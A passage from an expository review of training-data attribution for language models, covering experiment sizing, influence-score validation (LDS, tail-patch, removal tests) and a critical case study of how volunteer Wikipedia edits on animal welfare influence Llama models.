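where $\delta$ is the effect and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The value 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With these invented figures, $n$ is about 565, or 1,130 runs in total. Each of Speck and Shepard's runs took 9.8 hours, so 1,130 such runs would occupy one machine for about 15 months.

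Twin runs can reduce this number because a seed that makes one twin lean towards "Yes" often does the same to the other, and the subtraction removes what they share. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the twins' margins across seeds, the number of pairs is

$$n_{\text{pairs}}=\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

| Correlation between twins | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 565 |
| 0.5 | 283 |
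| 0.9 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 6 |

A correlation of 0.9 cuts the requirement to a tenth, or 57 pairs after rounding up. Complete runs for that many pairs would take less than seven weeks on the same machine. The formula slightly underestimates the number of pairs needed in small experiments, because the researcher also has to estimate the standard deviation from the data. Allowing for this raises a requirement of 6 pairs to 8.

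How much pairing by seed helps depends on the correlation between the paired results, and a researcher can't assume that it is high. When Speck and Shepard compared the barriers of the two prose groups, pairing by seed removed almost none of the variation. Their figures imply a correlation of about 0.07. The barrier is unusual because each value already compares a model with its unaltered twin, which may remove most of the seed's effect. The answer margin could well be more strongly correlated, but researchers would need to measure the correlation to find out.

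The correlation can also weaken as the twins diverge during training. Speck and Shepard's results imply that the standard deviation of the paired differences rose from about 0.009 nats at step 249 to 0.022 at the end of training for the invented account, and from about 0.011 to 0.069 for the true one. A pilot study that stops soon after the insertion would therefore make the full experiment look much easier than it is.

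A small pilot also gives only a rough estimate of how many pairs are needed. Suppose the differences within eight pairs of complete runs have a standard deviation of 0.134, the value for a correlation of 0.9. The 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from about 0.09 to 0.27, so the full experiment might need from 25 to 234 pairs. The eight pairs alone have a minimum detectable effect of about 0.155, three times the effect in this example.

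The number of runs needed also rises quickly as the effect gets smaller. Detecting an effect of 0.012, the mean in the example of averaged scores, would take about 9,800 runs in each group without pairing, or 980 pairs at a correlation of 0.9.

### Repeating part of pretraining

Researchers can save compute by retraining only a short stretch of training. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers have published the training data and many checkpoints. They loaded a checkpoint and its optimiser state, altered the data that came next, and trained up to a later checkpoint. For the 7-billion-weight model, this took only 150 steps.

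The researchers wanted to know which documents teach a model a fact. To suppress a fact that the model had learned in one stretch of training, they replaced the relevant documents with unrelated ones from the next stretch. To promote a fact that it learned later, they moved the relevant documents earlier. As a control, they also tracked the model's answers to all the other questions. In the experiments on simple facts, those answers hardly changed, so the edits had not damaged the model in general.

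In one experiment, researchers used BM25 to find the documents most relevant to a set of science questions. Replacing those documents lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 89.8% to 48.3%. One essay would have a far smaller effect, because the replacements for these questions made up between 11% and 21% of the documents, depending on the model and the search method.

Repeated training runs on the same data gave different results, which Nadkarni and colleagues attributed to noise from spreading the computation over many graphics processors. In the suppression tests on multiple-choice questions, the standard deviation across these reruns ranged from 0.8 to 4.9 percentage points. The researchers had selected questions that the original model answered correctly, yet models retrained on the original data got only 78% to 90% of them right. Without the reruns, they would have blamed the altered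 documents for part of this drop. They therefore trained three to five models for every condition.

Partial retraining measures a single essay's effect soon after the model reads it. Speck and Shepard found their clearest effect at that point and could not detect it at the end of training, so a short-term result is weak evidence about the finished model. Continuing each run to the end of training removes this problem, but then the only computation saved is the training before the essay.

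Twin runs may work better during fine-tuning, because the runs are short and usually start from a more stable point. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks tolerated disturbances orders of magnitude larger than newly initialized ones did. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and language models with more pretraining were sometimes less stable.

### Many experiments in one run

A single training run can also include many experiments, as long as they don't affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments while training one model with 1.5 billion weights. In one experiment, they added facts about invented people and places to the training text, and in another they added the answers to test questions. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the 210 billion training tokens. Five of them repeated earlier studies, and their results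 were consistent with the originals. On 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, the model scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for a model trained without the experiments.

The design requires independence. Let $Y_i^{S}$ be the outcome of experiment $i$ when the run contains the set of experiments $S$. The experiments are independent if

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \overset{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\}\cup T}$$

for every experiment $i$ and every set $T$ of the others, where $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two outcomes have the same distribution. In other words, adding or removing the other experiments leaves the result unchanged.

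Bordt and Pawelczyk propose a test, run before pretraining, for whether experiments interfere with each other. For each experiment, a researcher takes an existing checkpoint, trains it for a few steps with that experiment's data making up about 1% of the batches, and then measures the outcomes of all the experiments. The test worked as expected on standard benchmarks, where training on the answers to one set of science questions raised accuracy on a related set by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interference among the experiments, although the test was unsuitable for one of them. Because the test is short, it could miss interactions that build up slowly.

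Wei and colleagues used the same approach with models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They randomly chose how many times each inserted text appeared, from 0 to 256, so they could compare texts within one run. To check whether the different kinds of inserted text interfered with each other, they trained three more models, each with only one kind, and the results matched. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a test question was enough to raise average accuracy on three of the benchmarks. They could detect such small effects because they averaged over many questions.

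A study of opinions could use this design with two runs instead of hundreds. Suppose there are 565 contested questions and one essay for each. For each question, a coin toss decides which run trains on the essay, and the other run trains on a neutral text instead. Each question then gives one difference between a model trained on its essay and a model trained without it. If the standard deviation between runs is again 0.3 and the questions are independent, the two runs can detect an average effect of 0.05 with the same probability as 1,130 runs on one question. If the twin runs are correlated at 0.9, 57 questions would be enough.

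However, this measures the average effect of 565 different essays and reveals little about any one of them. It is also doubtful that the essays' effects are independent. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against combining experiments that target similar behaviour, and an essay on rent caps may also affect answers about the minimum wage if the model picks up a general political leaning. A researcher would have to test for such links first, and might have to keep only one essay from each policy area.

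### How the effect of one item shrinks as the data grows

Zheng Dai and David Gifford studied image generators by removing one training image at a time, in a paper published in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), they built each generator as an ensemble of many small models, each trained on a different slice of the data. To find out what an ensemble would produce without a certain image, they switched off every model trained on it, so they didn't need to retrain anything.

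For each generated picture, the researchers made all the alternative versions produced by removing different pieces of the training data. They call the distance between the original and the most different alternative the counterfactual radius, which is the largest effect that any one of those pieces had on the picture. They measured it in 24 ensembles trained on 256 to more than 160,000 images.

The radius shrank as an inverse power of the number of images:

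$$\text{radius}\propto N^{-a}$$

A hundred times as much data would make the radius ten times smaller if $a$ were 0.5, for example, and a hundred times smaller if $a$ were 1. The decline appeared whether Dai and Gifford compared pictures pixel by pixel or by their meaning.

Switching off part of an ensemble also removes what that part learned from other images, which could have caused the pattern. MIT reports that to check this, the researchers trained 1,282 separate models at a small scale, and the radius still shrank. It also shrank when they removed the same fraction of the data at every dataset size, so the cause was not simply that they had removed a smaller share of the larger datasets.

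Language models may well follow a similar pattern. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of training data, and for the same number of copies, the models trained on more data memorised the texts less well. But this result concerns memorisation, and MIT describes attribution decay in large language models as an open question. The exponent for images may not hold for text, and even the largest image collection in the study was tiny compared with a commercial chatbot's training data.

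The counterfactual radius also differs from an answer margin in what it measures. It describes how much one picture changes, while an answer margin can shift slightly in the same direction for every user who asks about rent caps. When "Yes" and "No" are almost equally likely, a shift too small to notice in one reply could still change the share of "Yes" answers over millions of replies.

Dai argues that it makes little sense to attribute an output to an item if removing that item leaves the output unchanged. This argument is weaker for contested questions, because similar texts can replace one another. Removing any one of a hundred essays supporting rent caps may not change the model's answer, but removing all of them might.

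If effects on the answer margin shrink as the data grows, measuring them directly becomes much harder in the largest models. The number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If an effect became ten times smaller and the variation between runs stayed the same, an experiment that needed 57 pairs would need about 5,650.

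## Testing scores on groups of texts and on known content

Measuring one text's effect by retraining takes many runs, so researchers usually test influence scores in easier ways. Many remove hundreds or thousands of texts at once, which changes the model's answers by more than they ordinarily vary between runs. Others choose content they can locate in the training data, such as every sentence about a certain fact, and check whether it gets high scores. Both approaches can expose a poor method, but a method can pass such a test and still give a single text the wrong score.

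### Why tests remove many texts

In Vary and colleagues' experiment with BERT, the standard deviation between seeds was an estimated 49 times the typical effect of one example. A researcher would therefore need to average about 2,400 runs just to reduce that noise to the size of the effect. But swapping one random half of the data for another changed the results more than twice as much as changing the seed did.

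Some researchers remove the texts with the highest scores, retrain the model, and compare the result with removing the same number of random texts. If removing the top-ranked texts changes the model's answers more, the ranking contains information about the group as a whole, but the test can't show which texts in the group were responsible. Other researchers calculate the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which compares predicted and actual results over many random subsets of the training texts. The tests of MAGIC used this method.

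### Calculating the LDS

For a removed subset $S$, the predicted and measured effects are

$$\hat e(S)=\sum_{z\in S}\text{score}(z),\qquad e(S)=m(D)-m(D\setminus S)$$

The LDS is their Spearman correlation over all the subsets. Here is a made-up example with four texts and their effects on the answer margin for the rent question.

| Text | True effect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants' handbook | +0.30 | +0.26 |
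| Landlords' newsletter | −0.20 | −0.24 |
| Newspaper interview | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| Essay for rent caps | +0.02 | −0.02 |

Suppose that the effects add up and that retraining has no noise. Removing four different pairs of texts then gives these results:

| Removed texts | Predicted effect | Measured effect | Rank in both columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook and interview | +0.38 | +0.40 | 1 |
| Handbook and essay | +0.24 | +0.32 | 2 |
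| Interview and essay | +0.10 | +0.12 | 3 |
| Newsletter and essay | −0.26 | −0.18 | 4 |

The two rankings are identical, so the LDS is 1, even though the essay's score has the wrong sign and the essay is in three of the four subsets. The LDS would still be 1 if the essay's score were any other number below +0.12, even −5.

Four subsets are too few for a real test, since two random rankings of four items match perfectly one time in 24. With hundreds of subsets, an error as large as −5 would lower the LDS, but small errors could still go unnoticed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts have typical effects of 1 and the other 9,900 have typical effects of 0.01. Suppose also that a method scores the 100 perfectly and gives the rest random scores of about the right size. If each subset is a random half of the texts, the LDS will be about 0.99, although 99% of the scores are random. One essay among billions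 of texts is far more likely to be among the texts with small effects.

Noise in the measurements can also make the LDS misleadingly low. If each measurement comes from a single model retrained with a new seed, noise as large as Vary and colleagues found would limit even perfect predictions of the average outcome to a correlation of about 0.92. The LDS also doesn't measure the size of the scores, because it compares only ranks, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged.

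### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Adding up scores is especially misleading when the training data contains several copies of a text. Suppose copies of an essay can raise the margin by at most 0.3 in total, and each copy adds half of the increase that remains.

| Copies in the training data | Rise in the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1500 |
| 2 | 0.2250 |
| 9 | 0.2994 |
| 10 | 0.2997 |

With ten copies of the essay in the data, removing one changes the margin by 0.0003. Ten such effects add up to 0.003, but removing all ten copies changes the margin by 0.3, a hundred times as much. An accurate leave-one-out score for each copy would therefore be close to zero, because that copy made almost no difference, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the essay had no effect.

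An LDS test would almost never reveal the problem. If every subset is a random half of the data, only about one in a thousand contains all ten copies, and practically none do if the subsets are 1% of the data.

Exact repetition is common in large text collections. Sindlinger and colleagues prepared training data from a sample of 341 million sentences in Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed texts. The sample included many patents and government filings with standard wording. Only 48% of the sentences remained after they deleted every exact repeat of an earlier one. Exact matching misses paraphrases and separate essays that make the same case in different words.

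Before scoring an essay, a researcher should therefore search the training data for copies and close paraphrases. If the claim is about the essay's argument, the researcher should remove the essay together with all of its copies and paraphrases.

### One extra training step

The tail-patch test, which Chang and colleagues used in their 2025 work on TrackStar, avoids retraining. A researcher trains the finished model for one extra step on a top-ranked text and measures how much more probable the answer becomes. For a contested question, the natural measure would be the change in the answer margin. If one method's top-ranked texts raise the margin more than another's, that method is better at finding texts that can push the finished model toward the answer.

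The test doesn't measure a text's effect during the original training run. A model that has already learned an essay's arguments may gain little from training on it again, even if the first exposure had a large effect. A text that was never in the training data, such as an essay written yesterday, might also raise the margin, but it can't have contributed to the answer the model gives today.

The test also favours plain gradient similarity because that method predicts the effect of a little more training, even if it poorly predicts what would happen if the model had been trained without the text.

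### Removing grammar and facts from the training data

Tests on known content usually assume that the planted or matching texts caused the model's behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues checked this assumption by retraining, using GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and remove the sentences that contain it.

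2. Train one model on all the data and another on the filtered data, starting from the same initial weights.

3. Keep the test items that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.

4. For each of these items, score a sample of about 5 million training sentences, and count how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contain the property. The share is called precision at 10.

They ranked the sentences by the influence contrast between the correct and the incorrect test sentence. The grammatical patterns were:

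- reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" rather than "The boy hurt herself"
- negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation or a question
- quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" rather than "There are all cars"
- word order in questions, as in "Which girls ran?" rather than "Which ran girls?"

The table shows the results for the largest model. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

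| Pattern | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Precision, gradient similarity | Precision, TrackStar | Precision, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

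K-FAC was the best of the three methods on every pattern, although the result for negative polarity items comes from only 33 test items. BM25 reached 100% on reflexive pronouns, roughly equalled K-FAC on word order in questions, and did worse on the other two patterns. Its perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun and comparing them amounts to searching for a word such as "himself". The researchers had used the same kind of word search to decide which sentences contained reflexives.

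Many of the high-scoring sentences without the pattern were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself". But the sentences that did contain the pattern mostly used the same words as the query. In the largest model, 96% of those retrieved for reflexives had the same pronoun as the query.

Facts were much harder. The researchers used pairs of names, such as Warsaw and Poland, that appeared together in at least ten training sentences. They counted a fact as learned only if the model preferred the right answer in all three phrasings of the fact. They then removed every sentence that contained both names and, for less common names, also the sentences that contained only one of them.

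| Training data | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Highest precision of any influence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

TrackStar did best on facts, and K-FAC was a close second. In K-FAC's top-ten lists for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to scaling the gradients to unit length, which gives a lot of weight to a name in a very short sentence.

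BM25 did worse than the best influence method on facts when the researchers ranked texts by their score for a correct sentence minus their score for an incorrect one. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ in one word, so the subtraction cancels the effect of the shared words and ranks texts mainly by whether they contain "France". BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone. Chang and colleagues had earlier found BM25 better than TrackStar at retrieving texts that state a fact.

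### How far these results go

The full and filtered models saw their data in different orders, and the study used a single seed, so some answers to the test items in step 3 may have changed because of the new order rather than the filtering. For the Wikipedia model, 261 facts went from right to wrong after the filtering, but 158 went from wrong to right. The researchers suggest that removing some names made it easier to choose the right answer to other questions. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of the 158, and if it does, it also caused some of the 261.

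Precision was generally higher on items the model had learned from the removed sentences than on items it had not. For reflexives and word order, however, the gap was small. The methods found sentences with the right pattern almost as well when the model hadn't learned the item from them, so much of the methods' success may reflect similarity rather than influence.

A text that argues a position would be harder to test. No single word marks an essay as favouring rent caps, so a word search can't identify such essays the way it can find texts containing "himself". The model could also learn the position from other texts. Of the 659 facts that the full Wikipedia model could recall, the filtered model could still recall 398, and opinions probably depend even less on a small set of sentences.

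A comparable experiment would remove all the essays in favour of rent caps, retrain with several seeds, and confirm that the margin falls. The scores should then rank the removed essays above essays that oppose rent caps. If they don't, they may only reflect an essay's topic rather than its position. Even a perfect result would not show how much any one essay contributed.

### Early failures on language models

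Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported an influential negative result in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two chat models, each with about 7 billion weights, on 20 harmful examples mixed with different numbers of harmless ones. They then checked whether the training example ranked most influential for a harmful reply was also harmful. The table shows how often it was for Llama 2.

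| Harmful share of the data | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

DataInf is a fast approximation of influence functions for models fine-tuned with adapters. RepSim uses no gradients and instead compares the model's internal activity on the two texts. Harmful examples made up 8% of the data, so a random pick would have succeeded 8% of the time, and none of the three gradient methods beat that rate. They did better on arithmetic problems, where at least 94% of their top choices were of the right type.

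Li and colleagues proposed three causes: approximating the inverse Hessian introduces errors, fine-tuning may stop before the weights converge, and changes in the weights need not correspond to changes in behaviour.

Later work has answered some of these objections. The study didn't test K-FAC, which clearly beat plain gradient similarity in the experiments on grammar. Replay attribution doesn't require convergence, and MAGIC's results on Gemma-2B show that gradients can predict the effect of removing groups of examples. The third cause is a strong objection to measuring influence by movement in the weights, but a weaker one to scores on the answer margin, because those scores estimate a change in the answer.

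The test also had a weakness, because Li and colleagues assumed that the harmful examples were the most influential and didn't check this by removing examples one at a time. RepSim's near-perfect results show that it finds similar examples, but those may not be the ones that changed the model.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

The practical complaint, that acting on influence scores often achieves little, has held up better. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with between 1 and 7 billion weights and studied how readily they declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on this behaviour. They then took the top or bottom 2.5% and either deleted the examples, counted them double, or kept each instruction and rewrote its response. After each change, they retrained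 from the same base model in the same data order.

Deleting examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from what the scores predicted. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the responses in the same examples had much larger effects in the intended direction. These effects were also larger than those of rewriting random examples.

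Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment for refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on HarmBench, a safety test where higher is better. The unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Change | Examples ranked as strengthening refusal | Examples ranked as weakening refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Count double | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
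| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

The score fell when the examples in the first column were counted double and rose when those in the second column were. These are the opposite of the predicted changes, but both are small enough to be noise. Rewriting responses to comply had a far larger effect. Rewriting random examples the same way produced about half of that effect, so that half came from the new responses alone.

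The researchers conclude that influence scores can identify examples where new content would have a strong effect, even if deleting those examples would not. This is useful for changing a model, but the deletion results matter more for learning what an existing essay did, because rewriting the essay would measure the effect of a different text. The deletion results give little reason to expect that removing a high-scoring essay would noticeably change the answer.

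### Agreement between methods

Two methods that accurately measure the same thing should rank texts in much the same order. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compared 12 methods on seven language models of up to 8 billion weights, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, separate embedding models (which turn texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning), or shared words. For each combination of model and dataset, it compared the methods' scores for 1,000 random documents.

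Methods agreed moderately well with others that used the same kind of information, but little with those that used a different kind. The rank correlation between gradient methods and embedding methods was negligible. This pattern mostly held across models and datasets. The texts that BM25 ranked as most similar often shared wording in their instructions, whereas those that gradient and embedding methods ranked as most similar more often shared a similar structure or type of answer.

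The study also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two texts another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. It was high even between gradient similarity and a method using the inverse Hessian, although their average rank correlation was negligible. The study interprets this as evidence that methods can agree on the relative importance of texts while disagreeing on the full ranking.

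A simpler explanation may be that the test fits a separate prediction rule for each query, and the rule can reverse the order. If one method ranks five texts from A to E and another ranks them from E to A, their correlation is −1, but the rule predicts every pair correctly. A mix of queries with matching and reversed orders could therefore produce high accuracy but an average correlation near zero. For a contested question, a reversed order would be a serious disagreement, because the text that one method ranks as pushing hardest towards "Yes" could be the one the other ranks as pushing hardest towards "No".

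Even two versions of the same method can rank the sentences with known content quite differently while finding that content about equally well. Sindlinger and colleagues compared different ways of compressing the gradients for K-FAC and EK-FAC, using 16 pairs of test sentences for each grammatical pattern. Scores from two of the compression methods had rank correlations of 0.90 or more with each other. Scores from a third, which compresses the query gradients as Grosse and colleagues did, had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those two, but its precision at 10 was at most 6 percentage points below the best.

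### Pooling noisy scores

Averages over many documents can be informative even when the individual scores are not, as with subject areas across seeds. If each score has a random error of about 1, the mean of 40,000 scores has a standard error of about 0.005, small enough to detect an average effect of 0.02.

A 2026 study of capability provenance (where in the training data a model's abilities come from) pooled noisy document scores into 576 bins. It checked the pooled scores by unlearning, which changes a finished model so that it loses what chosen texts taught it. Unlearning takes far less computation than retraining the model without a whole bin, but like the PBRF, it measures only how the finished model depends on those texts.

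Averaging scores over a bin of documents only reduces errors that are independent between documents. If a method gives short texts scores that are too high, as unit-length scaling seems to have done with the fragments about places and dates, the average for a bin of short texts will also be too high, no matter how many texts it contains. A bin's average also gives little information about any single essay in it.

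## A complete example: Wikipedia edits about animal welfare

Pro-Animal Wikipedians (PAW) is a group of volunteers who add sourced information about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on subjects such as restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. They have made 125 such edits on 115 pages. Brazilek and colleagues concluded from three experiments that these edits affect how language models handle animal welfare. The researchers disclose their ties to animal welfare organisations, and one of them, Gnauck, belongs to PAW.

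### Sections from the same articles

The first experiment used TrackStar, which compares the gradients of a text and a query, on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers took 36 pairs of sections from 31 pages. Each pair had a clear animal welfare section and another section of similar length from the same page, such as the company's history. This controls for each article's popularity and much of its style. They then ranked the 72 sections for 80 queries about animal welfare and 90 general queries about the same organisations, such as how many stores a supermarket has. The table shows the share of top places that went to PAW's sections, which would be 50% by chance.

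| Places | Animal welfare queries | General queries |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 68.0% | 51.7% |
| Top 10 | 66.6% | 49.4% |
| Top 15 | 63.7% | 48.3% |

The results for animal welfare queries are statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but those for general queries are compatible with chance. The p-values are probably too small, because they treat the queries as independent even though all of them were used to rank the same 72 sections.

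Most organisations had only one pair of sections, so at least three of the top five results for a query about one restaurant were usually sections about other organisations. TrackStar seems to have matched the topic of animal welfare more than the facts about that restaurant. A keyword search might have done as well, but the researchers didn't report that comparison.

TrackStar can also score a text that the model never trained on, so the experiment gives no evidence that the edits were in Llama's training data. Its scores can also predict the results of retraining poorly. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe the software that Brazilek and colleagues used and test it on GPT-2 with 400 retrained models. The linear datamodeling score was 0.18 for TrackStar and 0.98 for MAGIC.

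### Five training orders

The second experiment used MAGIC, which traces a text's effect back through a whole training run. Seven of the 125 edits had no recorded text, which left 118. The researchers mixed these with 118 random passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on all 236 texts. They trained a small adapter for one pass in batches of four, or 59 steps. They repeated the calculation under five training orders because a pilot for a separate experiment had suggested that scores from one run can vary with the seed in ways that validation within the run doesn't reveal.

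PAW's edits took all ten top places for the animal welfare queries under every order, and between four and six for the general queries. By MAGIC's estimate, removing an edit would raise the loss on the animal welfare queries by 0.0028 to 0.0039 more than removing a control passage, averaged over the texts. On the general queries, the difference was 0.0001 to 0.0006. That smaller difference was statistically significant under four of the five orders, so the researchers' statement that the edits had no effect on unrelated queries is slightly too strong.

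The perfect top-ten lists are weaker evidence than they seem, because a random Wikipedia passage is unlikely to contain much about cage-free eggs. Brazilek and colleagues deliberately chose unrelated controls because earlier versions of the edited articles would have shared names and some of the topic with the edits, making the comparison less clear. But an advocate needs to know whether PAW's edits have any effect beyond that of other writing on the same subject. A company's own statement about its egg suppliers might have scored just as highly. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest using animal welfare texts from other writers as controls.

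The results for the general queries rule out the explanation that the edits scored high only because they name the organisations. Most of the random passages don't name them, so if names alone had produced the high scores, the edits should have dominated the results for the general queries too.

### Edits that ranked high repeatedly

The order of the data affected which edits reached the top ten. Five of them did so under at least three of the five orders. *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary of the study posted online, names them:

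- Olive Garden's section on its parent company's promise to phase out eggs from battery cages, and on criticism of its slow progress (four orders)
- Dianne Feinstein's record on farm-animal legislation (three orders)
- a pig-farm review by New Zealand's animal welfare advisory committee (three orders)
- criticism of the African Development Bank for financing intensive animal farming (three orders)
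- a commitment on cage-free eggs for 2027 by the New Zealand supermarket chain New World (three orders).

Suppose instead that each order had put ten of the 118 edits in the top ten at random. Each edit would then have a probability of $p = 10/118$, or about 8.5%, of reaching any one list. The expected number of edits on at least three lists is

$$118\left[10p^3(1-p)^2+5p^4(1-p)+p^5\right]\approx 0.63$$

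The study found five. Random lists would produce five or more only about once in 2,000 repetitions. The edit about Olive Garden is on at least four lists, and random lists would produce an average of only 0.03 such edits. So some edits tend to rank higher than others when this model trains on these texts.

The lists still differed a great deal. The five named edits took 16 of the 50 places on them. The other 34 went to edits that were on only one or two lists, so 22 or more different edits reached the top ten under at least one order. On average, two lists shared between 1.8 and 3.5 edits, compared with 0.85 by chance. Someone who ran the calculation once and published the top ten would have named mostly different edits under another order.

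Brazilek and colleagues noticed that the five edits contain concrete, dated detail, such as specific commitments and the organisations that criticised them. The lowest-ranked edits were mostly short statements of a politician's position. It is plausible that concrete detail raised an edit's rank, but they formed this hypothesis after seeing the ranking. Sections on politicians may instead have ranked low because they were less relevant to the queries. Of the paper's ten example queries, nine are about businesses and one is about a politician. A researcher could test the two explanations by rewriting the Olive Garden section without its dates and names and measuring the influence of both versions.

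### Perplexity after fine-tuning

In the third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one model on the 118 edits and another on the 118 control passages. They compared the models by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8.4 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 8.4 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Perplexity on animal welfare text | Perplexity on control text |
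|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama 3.2 1B | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on PAW's edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on control passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The model trained on the edits had 32% lower perplexity on animal welfare text than the model trained on the controls, and 29% lower than the unmodified model. But the model trained on the controls improved almost as much on its own material, by 26%. Fine-tuning on nearly any collection of texts, including PAW's edits, makes a model better at predicting that collection.

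The abstract describes the animal welfare text as held out from training, but according to the methods section, the researchers tested the models on the same two sets they had used for training. Part of the improvement may come from memorizing the exact wording. The researchers also added or removed all 118 edits at once, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of any single edit.

### Prediction and stance

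Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that MAGIC measured how well the model predicts text, rather than what a chatbot says in conversation. Their example queries are questions and search phrases such as "Supermarket D animal welfare", with no answers attached. The reference pages for Bergson, which is developed by the research group EleutherAI, list a column for prompts and an optional one for answers. If the researchers left out the answers, MAGIC measured how well the model predicts the query itself, which is even further from what a chatbot says in conversation.

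In that case the scores would not measure stance. A section criticising Olive Garden for its slow progress and a press release praising the same progress would both make the phrase "Olive Garden animal welfare" more probable. They could get equal scores even if one made the model's answers about Olive Garden more critical and the other made them more favourable.

Including an answer in the query and ignoring the loss on the question would improve the measurement. This worked best by a wide margin in one of EleutherAI's *Experiment Walkthroughs*, which tested whether scores follow content or style. Each fact appeared in the training data in either a Shakespearean or a pirate style, and the query used the other style. EleutherAI expected plain gradient similarity to fail because the style would dominate. For a question of stance, the researcher would also need an opposing answer, so that the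 score estimates the effect on the margin between the two answers.

This example could also use longer replies. Quirke and colleagues describe a procedure in which the model writes several replies to a prompt and a second language model, the judge, rates how strongly each one shows a given behaviour. Bergson then weights the gradients of the replies by these ratings. Here the judge could rate how far each reply favours stricter welfare rules, although the result would depend on the judge and on the sampled replies.

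Wikipedia's style may also be poorly suited to changing a model's stance. *Assert, don't describe*, a study of how the wording of fine-tuning data affects models' views on animals, recommends asserting a position in moral terms over describing a scene neutrally. Wikipedia editors have to write neutrally, so PAW's edits might teach a model about cage-free pledges without making it much more sympathetic to hens.

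### What the repeats and the validation covered

The five seeds changed the order of the texts. Brazilek and colleagues don't report varying the adapter's initial weights. Every run started from the same pretrained model, so the spread between runs doesn't include differences between base models. The TrackStar experiment used a larger Llama model, but it measured something else and had no repeats.

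The researchers did ten runs, using five orders for each of two sets of queries. In each run, they removed five subsets of the texts and compared the predicted changes with the measured ones. The rank correlation was 1.00 every time. Two random rankings of five items match perfectly one time in 120, so a single run could not give a p-value below about 0.008. The published value, below $10^{-23}$, probably comes from an approximation in the statistics software that is inaccurate when the correlation is perfect. Ten perfect matches are still strong evidence that the summed scores rank subsets correctly.

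They are much weaker evidence about individual edits. Suppose the five subsets contained 8, 10, 11, 13 and 15 edits. A method that gave every edit the same score and every control passage a score of zero would predict that removing a subset with more edits does more damage. If the edits have broadly similar effects, that order would be correct, and the method would also reach a correlation of 1.00 without distinguishing between any two edits. EleutherAI's *Evaluation* page for Bergson describes a much stricter standard, validation with hundreds of retraining runs.

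Nor do perfect correlations within each run mean that the runs agree with one another, as the changing top-ten lists show.

None of the runs involved pretraining, which is when language models normally train on Wikipedia. Quirke and colleagues note that for models such as Llama, where only the final weights are available, researchers can use MAGIC only on their own fine-tuning runs. PAW's edits made up half the texts in the fine-tuning run, and at most 58 steps followed any edit. In pretraining, the edits would be a tiny share of the data, and the effect of a single exposure could fade over the many steps that follow.

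### The argument about dilution

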